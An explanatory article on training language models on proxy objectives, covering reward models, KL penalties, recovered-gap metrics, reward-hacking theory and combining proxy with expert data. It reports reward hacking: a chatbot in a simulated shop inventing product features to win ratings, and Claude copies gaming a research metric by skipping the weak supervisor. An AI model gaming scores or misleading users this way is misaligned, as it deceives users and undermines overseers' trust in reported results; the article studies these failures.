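# Training on a Proxy Objective When the Real Target Cannot Be Optimised Directly

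## Why some targets cannot be trained on, and what replaces them

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve a score. That score has to be available on demand, because training uses it many thousands of times. Much of what developers want from a model has no such score, including advice that turns out to be sound and code that does what its user had in mind. So they train on something they can score, and hope that the model also gets better at what they wanted.

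The *target objective* is what the developer wants, and the *proxy objective* is what training optimises in its place. Any improvement on the target that comes from training on the proxy is called *transfer*. Such substitutions are old and often harmless. For example, a developer building a classifier cares how many answers it gets wrong, but that count changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the developer minimises a smooth penalty instead.

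The substitution matters more when the target is hard to specify. In *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call any mismatch between what people want and the proxy a model learns from an "alignment problem", and they illustrate it with a self-driving car. The developer wants safe and comfortable driving but cannot write that as a formula, so the developer trains the car's model to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better than model B does, but handles rare hazards much worse. Hazards make up very little of the data, so A can get the better imitation score and still be more dangerous. By contrast, if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker accepts valid proofs and nothing else, so the proxy and the target are the same.

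Most cases lie somewhere between, and the central question is when a gain on the proxy is also a gain on the target. The proxy score alone cannot show this. Researchers have documented *overoptimisation*, the range of training in which the proxy still rises while the target falls. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) concludes from that work that optimising a proxy score does not by itself determine improvement in what people intended.

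### Three obstacles

Sometimes nobody can measure the target. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant, far more capable than its users, that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The same problem already arises with medical advice, where a rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a rare disease is clear and polite, but not whether it is sound. Hiring more raters does not remove the errors they share. Even people who hold or are studying for a doctorate get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites this figure to explain why correct labels for hard questions are scarce.

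Other targets can be measured, but too slowly or expensively to train on. For the benchmark *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. A modest training set of 10,000 comparisons would therefore take one expert more than five working years. The benchmark's developers also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures are close, but the grader was tested on outputs that had not been optimised to score well with it. Expert judgements of this quality remain useful as a *gold measure*, the best available measurement of the target, which developers reserve for evaluation.

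Some targets can be measured only after a delay. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which a customer asks a chatbot about three products, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. The customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. The researchers also scored the purchase itself. A product that lacked the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and any other purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When they trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on the immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero. The model had learned to claim features that the products did not have, such as 8K resolution on a television. A larger language model played both customer and rater in these training runs, so the size of the effect among real shoppers is less certain. But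 the same problem can arise whenever raters judge a conversation before they know its outcome.

The remaining obstacle is that a developer may be unable to train the model they want to improve, even with an excellent measure of the target, such as accuracy on arithmetic problems with known answers. The company that owns the model may keep the weights private, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, or the model may be too large to tune on the developer's hardware. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from these two situations.

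### What developers train on instead

A *reward model* stands in for human judgement. Developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers, fit a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to score as many answers as training requires.

A *checkable task* is a task similar to the target, with results that a program can verify. Examples include mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. The score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure whether the skill transfers to work that no program can check.

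Developers can also train a more capable model, the *strong student*, on labels from a less capable one, the *weak supervisor*. Burns and colleagues used this arrangement as a stand-in for people supervising models that know more than they do.

With a *proxy model*, developers keep the same score but train a different model. They tune a small model and apply the resulting change to a large one. Liu and colleagues do this by adding the difference between the small model's tuned and untuned predictions to the large model's predictions. A more recent method, *Proxy OPD* (2026), instead trains the large model to absorb the small model's update, which requires access to the large model's weights.

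Simulators and synthetic data also serve as proxies elsewhere in machine learning. A robot that makes every attempt in the physical world learns slowly and can damage itself or its surroundings, so engineers train it in simulation. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, warn that directly optimising a hand-made proxy of this kind might not improve performance on the original problem, because the proxy introduces its own bias. Developers also train one proxy on another. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained reward models on a weak supervisor's labels.

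### How the training works

The *base model* is the model before tuning on the proxy. Often it has only been pretrained, so it has learned only to continue text. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert prompts such a model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar facts. A fully trained assistant of the same size answers in two sentences.

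*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers, and each update makes the next token of those answers more probable. Someone must supply those answers, whereas *reinforcement learning* on a reward requires only a score. The model writes several answers, the reward function scores each one, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The score can come from a checking program or a reward model.

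To build a reward model, developers show raters a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. The model assigns each answer a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater picks answer A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The fitted model predicts what raters choose, so if they favour long or confident answers, the reward will too.

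Developers usually limit how far this kind of training may carry a model from its starting point, and they measure the movement with the *KL divergence*. For each possible output x, let P(x) be its probability under the tuned model and Q(x) its probability under the base model. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Take a question with two possible answers that the base model gives equally often. If tuning shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the base model gave one answer only 1% of the time and tuning raises it to 50%, the divergence is 1.61. The measure therefore gives the most weight to outputs that the base model rarely produced. According to Lambert, developers of most current systems subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so the model benefits from departing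 from its old behaviour only if its score rises by more than the penalty.

A model can raise its score in ways that leave the target unimproved or worse, which is called *reward hacking*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without adequately checking correctness. Training the weights on it makes the model wordier. Picking the best-scoring answer from a batch favours wordy ones, and an automatic search over prompts can arrive at an instruction to elaborate. All three methods can exploit the flaw without any understanding that it exists. The chatbot that invented television features is an example of the same failure with higher stakes.

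Whether a flawed proxy can still do good depends partly on what the model knew beforehand. *Elicitation* is training that brings out an ability the model already had, while teaching gives it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that elicitation and teaching can raise accuracy by the same amount. To distinguish the two, they propose measuring how much generalisable information the model absorbs from the data. They add up the bits needed to encode each training label using the model's prediction just before it learns from that label, then subtract the bits the trained model would need to encode the labels of the same number of new examples. The result is almost zero for random labels, which contain no pattern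 that carries over to new examples.

The distinction matters for proxies because a poor signal may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but it cannot teach what it does not contain. Burns and colleagues hope that weak labels need only draw out existing knowledge, since a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Lambert supports the elicitation view with a case in which developers raised a small open model's average across popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by changing little besides the training that follows pretraining. But as developers devote a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, he expects the view to hold mainly for lighter tuning.

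### Measuring how much carries over

Researchers often express transfer as a *recovered gap*, the share of the improvement available from training on the target that training on the proxy achieves:

recovered gap = (score after proxy training − baseline) / (score after target training − baseline)

All scores measure the target. If the baseline is 60, training on the target itself gives 80 (the ceiling), and training on the proxy gives 74, then the recovered gap is 14/20, or 70%.

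The formula for the recovered gap includes a ceiling, which researchers need target data to establish. They can therefore compute the gap only in experiments where the target was available and they chose to withhold it from training, not in cases where nobody can measure the target.

Studies also use different baselines. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's score, so 0% means that the student did no better than its teacher. Hase and colleagues, who train on easy questions and test on hard ones, use the score of the same model before any training, and Liu and colleagues likewise use their untuned large model. The choice of baseline can change whether training appears to have helped. Suppose that in the example above 60 is the weak supervisor's score, and that the strong model would have scored 76 with no training. The recovered gap is still 70% when measured from the supervisor's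 score, but it is −50% when measured from the untrained model's score, because training on the weak labels made the model worse. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because they had found that an untrained stronger model can greatly outperform a trained weaker one.

The percentage of the gap recovered also depends on the baseline in published results. On a set of arithmetic word problems, Liu and colleagues' large model scored 9.6% untuned, 32.0% with help from a small tuned model, and 51.8% after direct tuning. The small tuned model scored 23.0% alone. The help therefore closed 53% of the gap to direct tuning measured from the untuned large model, but only 31% measured from the small tuned model, so percentages from studies with different baselines are not comparable.

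A narrow gap between the weak and ceiling models makes the ratio unstable even within one study. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solved 11.4% of 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling model 19.6%, so each additional problem the student solved raised the recovered gap by more than two percentage points. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a pairing in which the weak model scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. The measure is invalid there, because a student that scored 88.8%, worse than both, would be recorded as recovering 200% of the gap.

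The recovered gap can itself become a proxy once someone optimises it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for training methods that would raise it. They reached 0.97 on a chat dataset, with two small open models as supervisor and student, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Some attempts gamed the metric. On mathematics tasks, one copy found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student give that answer without using the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It then tried the most effective legitimate method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement, though it cautions that it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

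## Choosing a proxy: when improving it also improves the target

For a few kinds of proxy, improving the proxy has been proven to improve the target under certain conditions. Most proxies for language models fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so the conditions are a guide to what can go wrong.

### Penalties that stand in for errors

The best understood case is a classifier trained to minimise a penalty instead of the number of wrong answers. Suppose it sorts emails into spam (labelled +1) and everything else (−1). It gives each email a score and classifies it by the score's sign. The *margin* m is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the decision is right. For each email, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m) and the squared loss is (1 − m)². Both fall steadily as a misclassified email's score moves towards the correct side of zero.

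Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how much a low penalty guarantees about errors. They measure both quantities as an *excess*, the amount above the lowest value that any classifier could reach on the same kind of data. Their theorem has the form

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess penalty

where the function ψ depends on the penalty. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess penalty of 0.04 means that the error rate is at most 0.04, or four percentage points, above the best possible. For the squared loss ψ(θ) = θ², and the same excess of 0.04 guarantees only that the error rate is within 0.2 of the best, because 0.2² = 0.04. For the exponential loss, which the algorithm AdaBoost uses, the figure is 0.28.

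No bound of this form can be tighter, because for any excess error there are data on which the excess penalty comes arbitrarily close to ψ. But the bound covers the worst case, and a tighter one holds when few emails are close calls. The hinge loss also isn't necessarily the better choice, since an excess penalty of 0.04 may be harder to reach with one penalty than with another.

Some penalties that look just as reasonable carry no guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a penalty equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. It always falls as the margin rises, and it falls faster for negative margins than for positive ones. Suppose 60% of a group of emails with identical features are spam. The classifier should label them spam, but the average penalty is lowest at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither label. This happens because the penalty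 has a kink at zero. A convex penalty (one that curves upwards or runs straight) carries the guarantee exactly when it is smooth at zero and slopes downwards there.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier can be any function. Real models are restricted, and a restricted model may have to get some examples wrong to get others right. Suppose a classifier can only multiply its input x by a single weight w, and 90% of the examples have x = 1 and the label +1, while the rest have x = 10 and the label −1. Any positive weight gets 90% of the examples right. But the hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, which gets 90% of them wrong, because a positive weight incurs a large penalty on the few examples with x = 10. With the same loss, a classifier that could score the two inputs separately would have no penalty and no errors.

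*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives bounds for particular classes of model, including linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. For smooth penalties, the bound on the error shrinks near zero only as the square root of the excess penalty, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess penalty to a quarter. This result covers cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise when they learn to predict the next token. Zhong also cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which penalties that suited the restricted model but lacked the general guarantee performed much better than a penalty that had the general guarantee.

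All these results take the labels as given. A reward model's labels are raters' choices, and nothing in the theory connects those choices to the quality of the answers.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Another proof concerns tasks where the target can be scored, but only rarely or late. Reinforcement learning is slow when a model receives a reward only for reaching a distant goal, so developers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. These added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. When Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely.

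Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward loses for each step of delay. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays when it leaves one.

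Suppose an agent starts at A, can move between A and B, and can move from B to a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 9 because the reward is discounted by one step. To encourage progress, the developer might add a flat bonus of 3 for every move from A to B, or instead give B a potential of 3 and A and the goal a potential of 0. With the potentials, moving from A to B earns 2.7 and moving back loses 3.

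| Bonus | Going straight to the goal | Circling between A and B for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Flat bonus of 3 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Bonus from the potential | 9 | 0 |

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which for a language model is its distribution of outputs. Under the flat bonus, the best policy is to circle. With the potential, whatever bonus the agent gains on reaching a state is subtracted when it leaves. The total bonus then depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

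*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may make an inferior policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment. For example, suppose a developer rewards a model for correct final answers and adds a fixed bonus for each reasoning step that looks sound. The model can then earn more of the bonus by writing more steps.

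The guarantee holds only if the original reward stays in the sum, so the developer must already be able to score the target. It helps when that score is too sparse to learn from.

### Why no useful proxy is safe against every policy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could safely replace the target's score altogether. They call a proxy and a target *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no change of policy that raises its score can lower the target's.

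Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the developer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, since it never ranks a plan above one the owner values more. If the developer rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner disagrees. Rewarding rooms equally when their values differ can cause a similar problem. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards are safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom still scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, although it is worth only 2.5 to the owner.

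The safe cases depend on the robot having only eight possible plans, in which each room is either cleaned or not. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally fails too. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's objective. A robot that cleans only the attic 60% of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.6 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but lowers the owner's.

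This is an instance of a general theorem that if a proxy is unhackable over all policies and does not give every policy the same score, it must rank policies exactly as the target does. The proof is short when policies can remember the past. Unhackability means that no policy scores higher than another on one measure and lower on the other, so some policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow the best policy throughout with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise from their minimum to their maximum, so every policy's target score matches that of some p, and so does its proxy score, though perhaps for a different p. Suppose a policy matches p = 0.6 on the target but p = 0.8 on the proxy. Then p = 0.7 gives a higher target score than that policy but a lower proxy score, which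 contradicts unhackability. The two values of p must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy and the target rank policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies without memory and to any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. One such set contains all policies whose proxy score is within a fixed distance of the best, so the theorem still applies even if training avoids low-scoring behaviour. A shaped reward passes the test because it ranks all policies in the same order as the original reward, but a developer needs the original reward to construct it.

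For any finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that the target has an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from it. A developer choosing among a dozen finished models has such a list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of the proof, which fails if the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie along a single line. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the proof builds that proxy from the target reward.

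The same paper also considers simulators as proxies. The developer may have the right reward but an imperfect model of how the world responds, so the simulator can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality. On large sets of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable, as they are for rewards. But the result for finite lists does not carry over to simulators. Even for a short list of policies, there may be no simulator that is imperfect in a nontrivial way yet safe from reversals. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which serious reversals are impossible.

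Skalse and colleagues point out that, despite these theorems, a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and developers have usually avoided it. Their definition also counts reversals that training would never find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not find a policy that solves climate change, although such a policy would score badly on clean dishes and very well on human welfare. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition too restrictive and require only that the proxy and target be correlated on the base policy's behaviour. The theorems still rule out a proxy that a developer can optimise without regard to which policies training reaches.

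### Training must reach the target through the proxy

If no useful proxy is safe everywhere, much depends on how a particular kind of training raises the score. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths takes years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* such as blood pressure or tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when such a substitution is sound. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must carry information about the true outcome, and the whole of the treatment's effect on the outcome must show up in the surrogate. The last condition means that once one knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing whether the patient took the drug adds nothing to the prediction:

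P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Improving a proxy can make the target worse even when the proxy predicts the target in untreated patients, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed. Among people who have had a heart attack, those with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress such beats. The trial first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats it had suppressed to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Everyone who stayed on the drug had therefore already improved on the proxy. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused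 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

The irregular beats were a sign of danger, and the drugs reduced them. But the drugs also had other effects on the heart, which more than doubled the death rate and which measuring the beats more accurately would not have revealed.

For a language model, training is the treatment, so Prentice's condition requires that answers with a given proxy score be just as good, on average, after training as before. A reward model may assign high scores to clear answers because clear answers in its data were usually correct. If training makes the model's answers clearer without making them more accurate, a high score becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, satisfied customers had probably been well served until the chatbot learned to raise satisfaction by inventing product features.

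A developer can test this condition by taking answers with equal proxy scores from the model before and after training, and comparing them on the gold measure. If the later answers are worse, training has raised proxy scores in ways that do not improve the target. A pass applies only to the intervention tested. CAST's result for two drugs did not settle the question for every way of suppressing irregular beats. Similarly, a reward that works well for choosing among a few answers may fail under long reinforcement learning.

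### Signal strength and alignment

A proxy has to give the model something to learn from as well as agree with the target, so the proxy that agrees most closely is not always the best choice.

A common way to train on successes is to sample many attempts from a model, keep those that succeed, and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this method using a choice between two actions, one that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. The base policy picks each equally often, so the better action accounts for 50.5% of its successes, and a model trained to imitate them will choose that action 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the improvement available. Although the training signal is the target itself, it is too weak to change the model's behaviour much.

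Russo calls the relevant quantity *action-influence*. It is the square of the standard deviation of success rates across the base policy's actions divided by their average. In the example it is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, and the relative improvement from one round of imitation is also exactly 0.0001. Training on true successes therefore cannot make the policy worse if the model imitates them exactly, but it can fail by leaving the policy almost unchanged.

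Replacing the true criterion for success with a proxy changes the improvement at each decision by a factor that Russo derives exactly:

(gain from proxy) / (gain from target) = √(proxy's action-influence / target's action-influence) × correlation

The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy distinguishes between actions than the target does. The correlation, taken over the actions of the base policy, measures alignment, meaning whether actions that score higher on the proxy also tend to score higher on the target. Suppose that in the example above the worse action passes some proxy test 20% of the time and the better one 80%. The proxy's action-influence is (0.3/0.5)² = 0.36, so the square root is √(0.36/0.0001) = 60, and the correlation is 1. One round of imitation then raises the true success rate to 0.503, which is 60% of the available improvement instead of 1%. If the pass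 rates were swapped, the correlation would be −1 and the loss would be 60 times as large as the original gain.

Developers face this trade-off when they keep only the attempts that score above a threshold. Russo simulates it with 100 actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action reliably earns about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are erratic, with rewards bunched near 0 and 1. Moderately high thresholds work much better than using the unmodified rewards. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action passes about 92% of the time and the most erratic of the others about 35%. At 0.99, the reliable action passes less than 2% of the time and the most erratic ones about 14%. The filter then favours actions that got lucky, and the average reward falls.

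Russo's result describes one exact round of imitation with unlimited data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning on a reward model. It compares a reward's accuracy, how often it ranks two answers correctly, with its *reward variance*, how far apart it scores the answers that the model is likely to give. A reward that scores three typical answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no training signal. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum time rises tenfold.

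One experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. Five weaker reward models were trained on its judgements, using different mixtures of data. A sixth proxy was an altered version of the true reward that ranked every answer the same way but separated the answers less. With all rewards on the same scale, this perfectly accurate proxy had a variance of 0.111, while one of the weaker reward models had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly, which had a variance of 0.256.

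After one pass, the rise in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of the two correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but uninformative, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. The advantage of the weaker rewards was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could begin to fall.

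High variance does not help either if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it increased its own reward the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. The most effective reward model also differed between language models, since variance depends on which answers a language model tends to give. For example, a pass-or-fail test has variance p(1 − p) when the model passes with probability p, which is 0.25 for a model that passes half the time and about 0.01 for one that passes 1% of the time. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of answers cannot measure how variance changes with the language model.

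### Questions to ask of a candidate proxy

A developer who wants code that does what its user intended might consider using automated tests as the proxy. Several questions are worth settling before training.

- What would a perfect score leave out? The tests may not cover unusual inputs or whether anyone can maintain the code. If the developer can name an important omission, more training on the tests will not supply it.
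- Can this model get close to a perfect score? If it can't, it will have to sacrifice some tests to pass others, and the proxy has to weigh those failures as the user would. Ten tests of formatting and one of data loss, all counted equally, would not.
- How could training raise the score without improving the code? A model might write special cases for the inputs that the tests use. The developer can look for such routes by trying to pass the tests dishonestly, and can keep some tests out of training.
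- Do the base model's attempts receive different scores? The developer can sample, say, 16 attempts at each problem. Where all 16 fail or all 16 pass, the tests provide no signal, and easier or harder problems would be more useful.
- Among those attempts, are the ones with higher scores actually better? This requires the gold measure, perhaps an experienced programmer's review of a few hundred attempts. If the agreement is only partial, a little target data may be able to correct the proxy, under conditions of its own.

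The answers to the last two questions change as the model does. The model starts to solve every time the problems that once separated good attempts from bad, and a test that honest attempts passed may begin to reward something else. The developer therefore has to sample and review again during training.

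## Combining plentiful proxy data with a little target data

Developers who train on a flawed proxy often have some target data as well. A company building a medical assistant might have thousands of medical students compare answers, and collect a few hundred comparisons from experienced doctors. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) asked when proxy data reduces the amount of target data a model needs.

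### Why more proxy data does not help

If training maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

for prompt x and answer y. Suppose the base model recommends tests and painkillers equally often for some complaint, and β = 1. If experts rate tests 2 points higher than painkillers, the best policy recommends tests 88% of the time. If students rate painkillers 2 points higher, the best policy by their standard recommends tests only 12% of the time. Collecting more student comparisons measures the students' preferences more precisely, so it brings the model closer to 12%.

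Pooling the two datasets changes little when one is much larger. With 10,000 student comparisons of these two answers and 100 expert ones, about 13% of the pooled comparisons favour tests, and a model fitted to them recommends tests at about the same rate.

Developers can instead give each expert comparison more weight, or train a separate model on each data source and average the two. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) analysed both methods for linear prediction. A model fitted to scarce target data is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample, while one fitted to abundant proxy data is stable but biased. Both methods trade one kind of error against the other, and Bastani proved that they improve on the single-source models by at most a constant factor. A larger gain requires an assumption about how the proxy and the target are related.

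### What students and experts must share

Zhu and colleagues give the example of two university students in their twenties who wake with a headache every morning and describe it in different words. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can have a serious cause, such as a tumour, and orders a blood test. The doctors disagree, but each regards the two patients as the same case. A little expert advice on morning headaches could therefore correct the student doctor's advice to everyone who has them.

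Four conditions make this precise. Let π_proxy(x) be the distribution of answers students would give to prompt x, and π_target(x) the distribution experts would give.

*Shared level sets* means that students distinguish between two prompts exactly when experts do:

π_target(x₁) = π_target(x₂) if and only if π_proxy(x₁) = π_proxy(x₂)

*Image inclusion* means that whatever experts would answer to some prompt, students would answer to some prompt too, though perhaps to the wrong one. With X as the set of all prompts,

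π_target(X) ⊆ π_proxy(X)

A student who orders blood tests for other complaints, but not for morning headaches, can still meet this condition.

There must also be a *low-dimensional encoding*. A decoder φ turns a short list of D numbers into a distribution over answers, and its range covers everything the students would say:

π_proxy(X) ⊆ φ(V), where V ⊂ ℝ^D

Two lists must be close together exactly when the distributions they produce are similar. No short list could describe every possible distribution over texts, but Zhu and colleagues expect the distributions over valid medical advice to be a small subset of these.

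Finally, the map from the students' answers to the experts' must be *Lipschitz*, which limits how sharply expert advice can change when student advice changes. For some fixed number L,

d(π_target(x₁), π_target(x₂)) ≤ L · d(π_proxy(x₁), π_proxy(x₂))

where d is β times the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two distributions give to the same answer. If L = 3 and the students' answers to two prompts are 0.1 apart, the experts' answers can be at most 0.3 apart.

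In a later poster, Zhu and colleagues drop the separate condition on level sets and keep this inequality. It still requires experts to treat two prompts alike whenever students do, because the right-hand side is then zero. Students may now draw distinctions that experts ignore, but this does no harm because a correction can map the students' two answers to the same expert advice.

The correction fails in the opposite case, and the headache example comes close to it. Suppose the student doctor gives the same advice for a headache at the end of a stressful day, for which the expert would also prescribe painkillers. A correction that starts from the student's advice then cannot distinguish the two complaints. For a correction to work, the student must answer them at least slightly differently, and if the difference is very slight, L must be large.

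Zhu and colleagues expect shared level sets to fail with crowd workers who have no medical background, because they may not recognise which details of a complaint matter. They doubt that these workers could express the full range of medical advice, as image inclusion requires. They also do not expect the Lipschitz condition to hold for preferences crowdsourced on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

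### From the conditions to a small adapter

The conditions allow a developer to learn most of the expert policy from student data:

1. Because of the low-dimensional encoding, the student policy splits into an encoder, which turns a prompt into D numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into answers.
2. Because of image inclusion, the same decoder can produce every expert answer.
3. Because of shared level sets, prompts with the same student code also have the same expert code. A function from student codes to expert codes therefore exists, and this is the *adapter*.
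4. Because of the Lipschitz condition, the adapter changes gradually, so an expert's judgement on one case is informative about similar cases.

Leaving out a linear layer that Zhu and colleagues place before the decoder, the result is

π_proxy = decoder ∘ encoder

π_target = decoder ∘ adapter ∘ encoder

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. Suppose D = 1 and the code measures urgency from 0 to 1. Students place morning headaches at 0.3 and experts place them at 0.7. A few expert comparisons teach the adapter to move 0.3 to 0.7. The encoder already gives every phrasing of the complaint the code 0.3, so the correction applies to all of them.

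The developer first trains the encoder and decoder on the student comparisons, then freezes them and trains only the adapter on the expert comparisons. Both stages use *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a policy to match comparisons without training a separate reward model.

The main theorem assumes that the first stage has recovered the encoder and decoder exactly. It then gives a number of expert comparisons that is enough to bring the measured loss within ε of the true loss, with high probability, for every adapter under consideration. With the constants merged into c and a small term for the confidence level left out, this number grows as

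(D / ε²) · (c√D / ε)^D · log(c√D / ε)

A second theorem covers training on expert data alone. Its formula has the same form but replaces D with D′, the dimension of a general-purpose numerical representation of prompts, which the paper assumes is much larger than D. Because the dimension appears in the exponent, the two formulas give very different results.

The formulas are not useful for deciding how much expert data to collect. With D = 2, ε = 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the first formula gives about 2.7 billion expert comparisons, and adding a third dimension multiplies this by nearly 4,000. Both theorems also give only sufficient numbers, so training on expert data alone might need fewer comparisons. The theorems support the idea that a smaller correction needs less expert data, but they don't show how much less.

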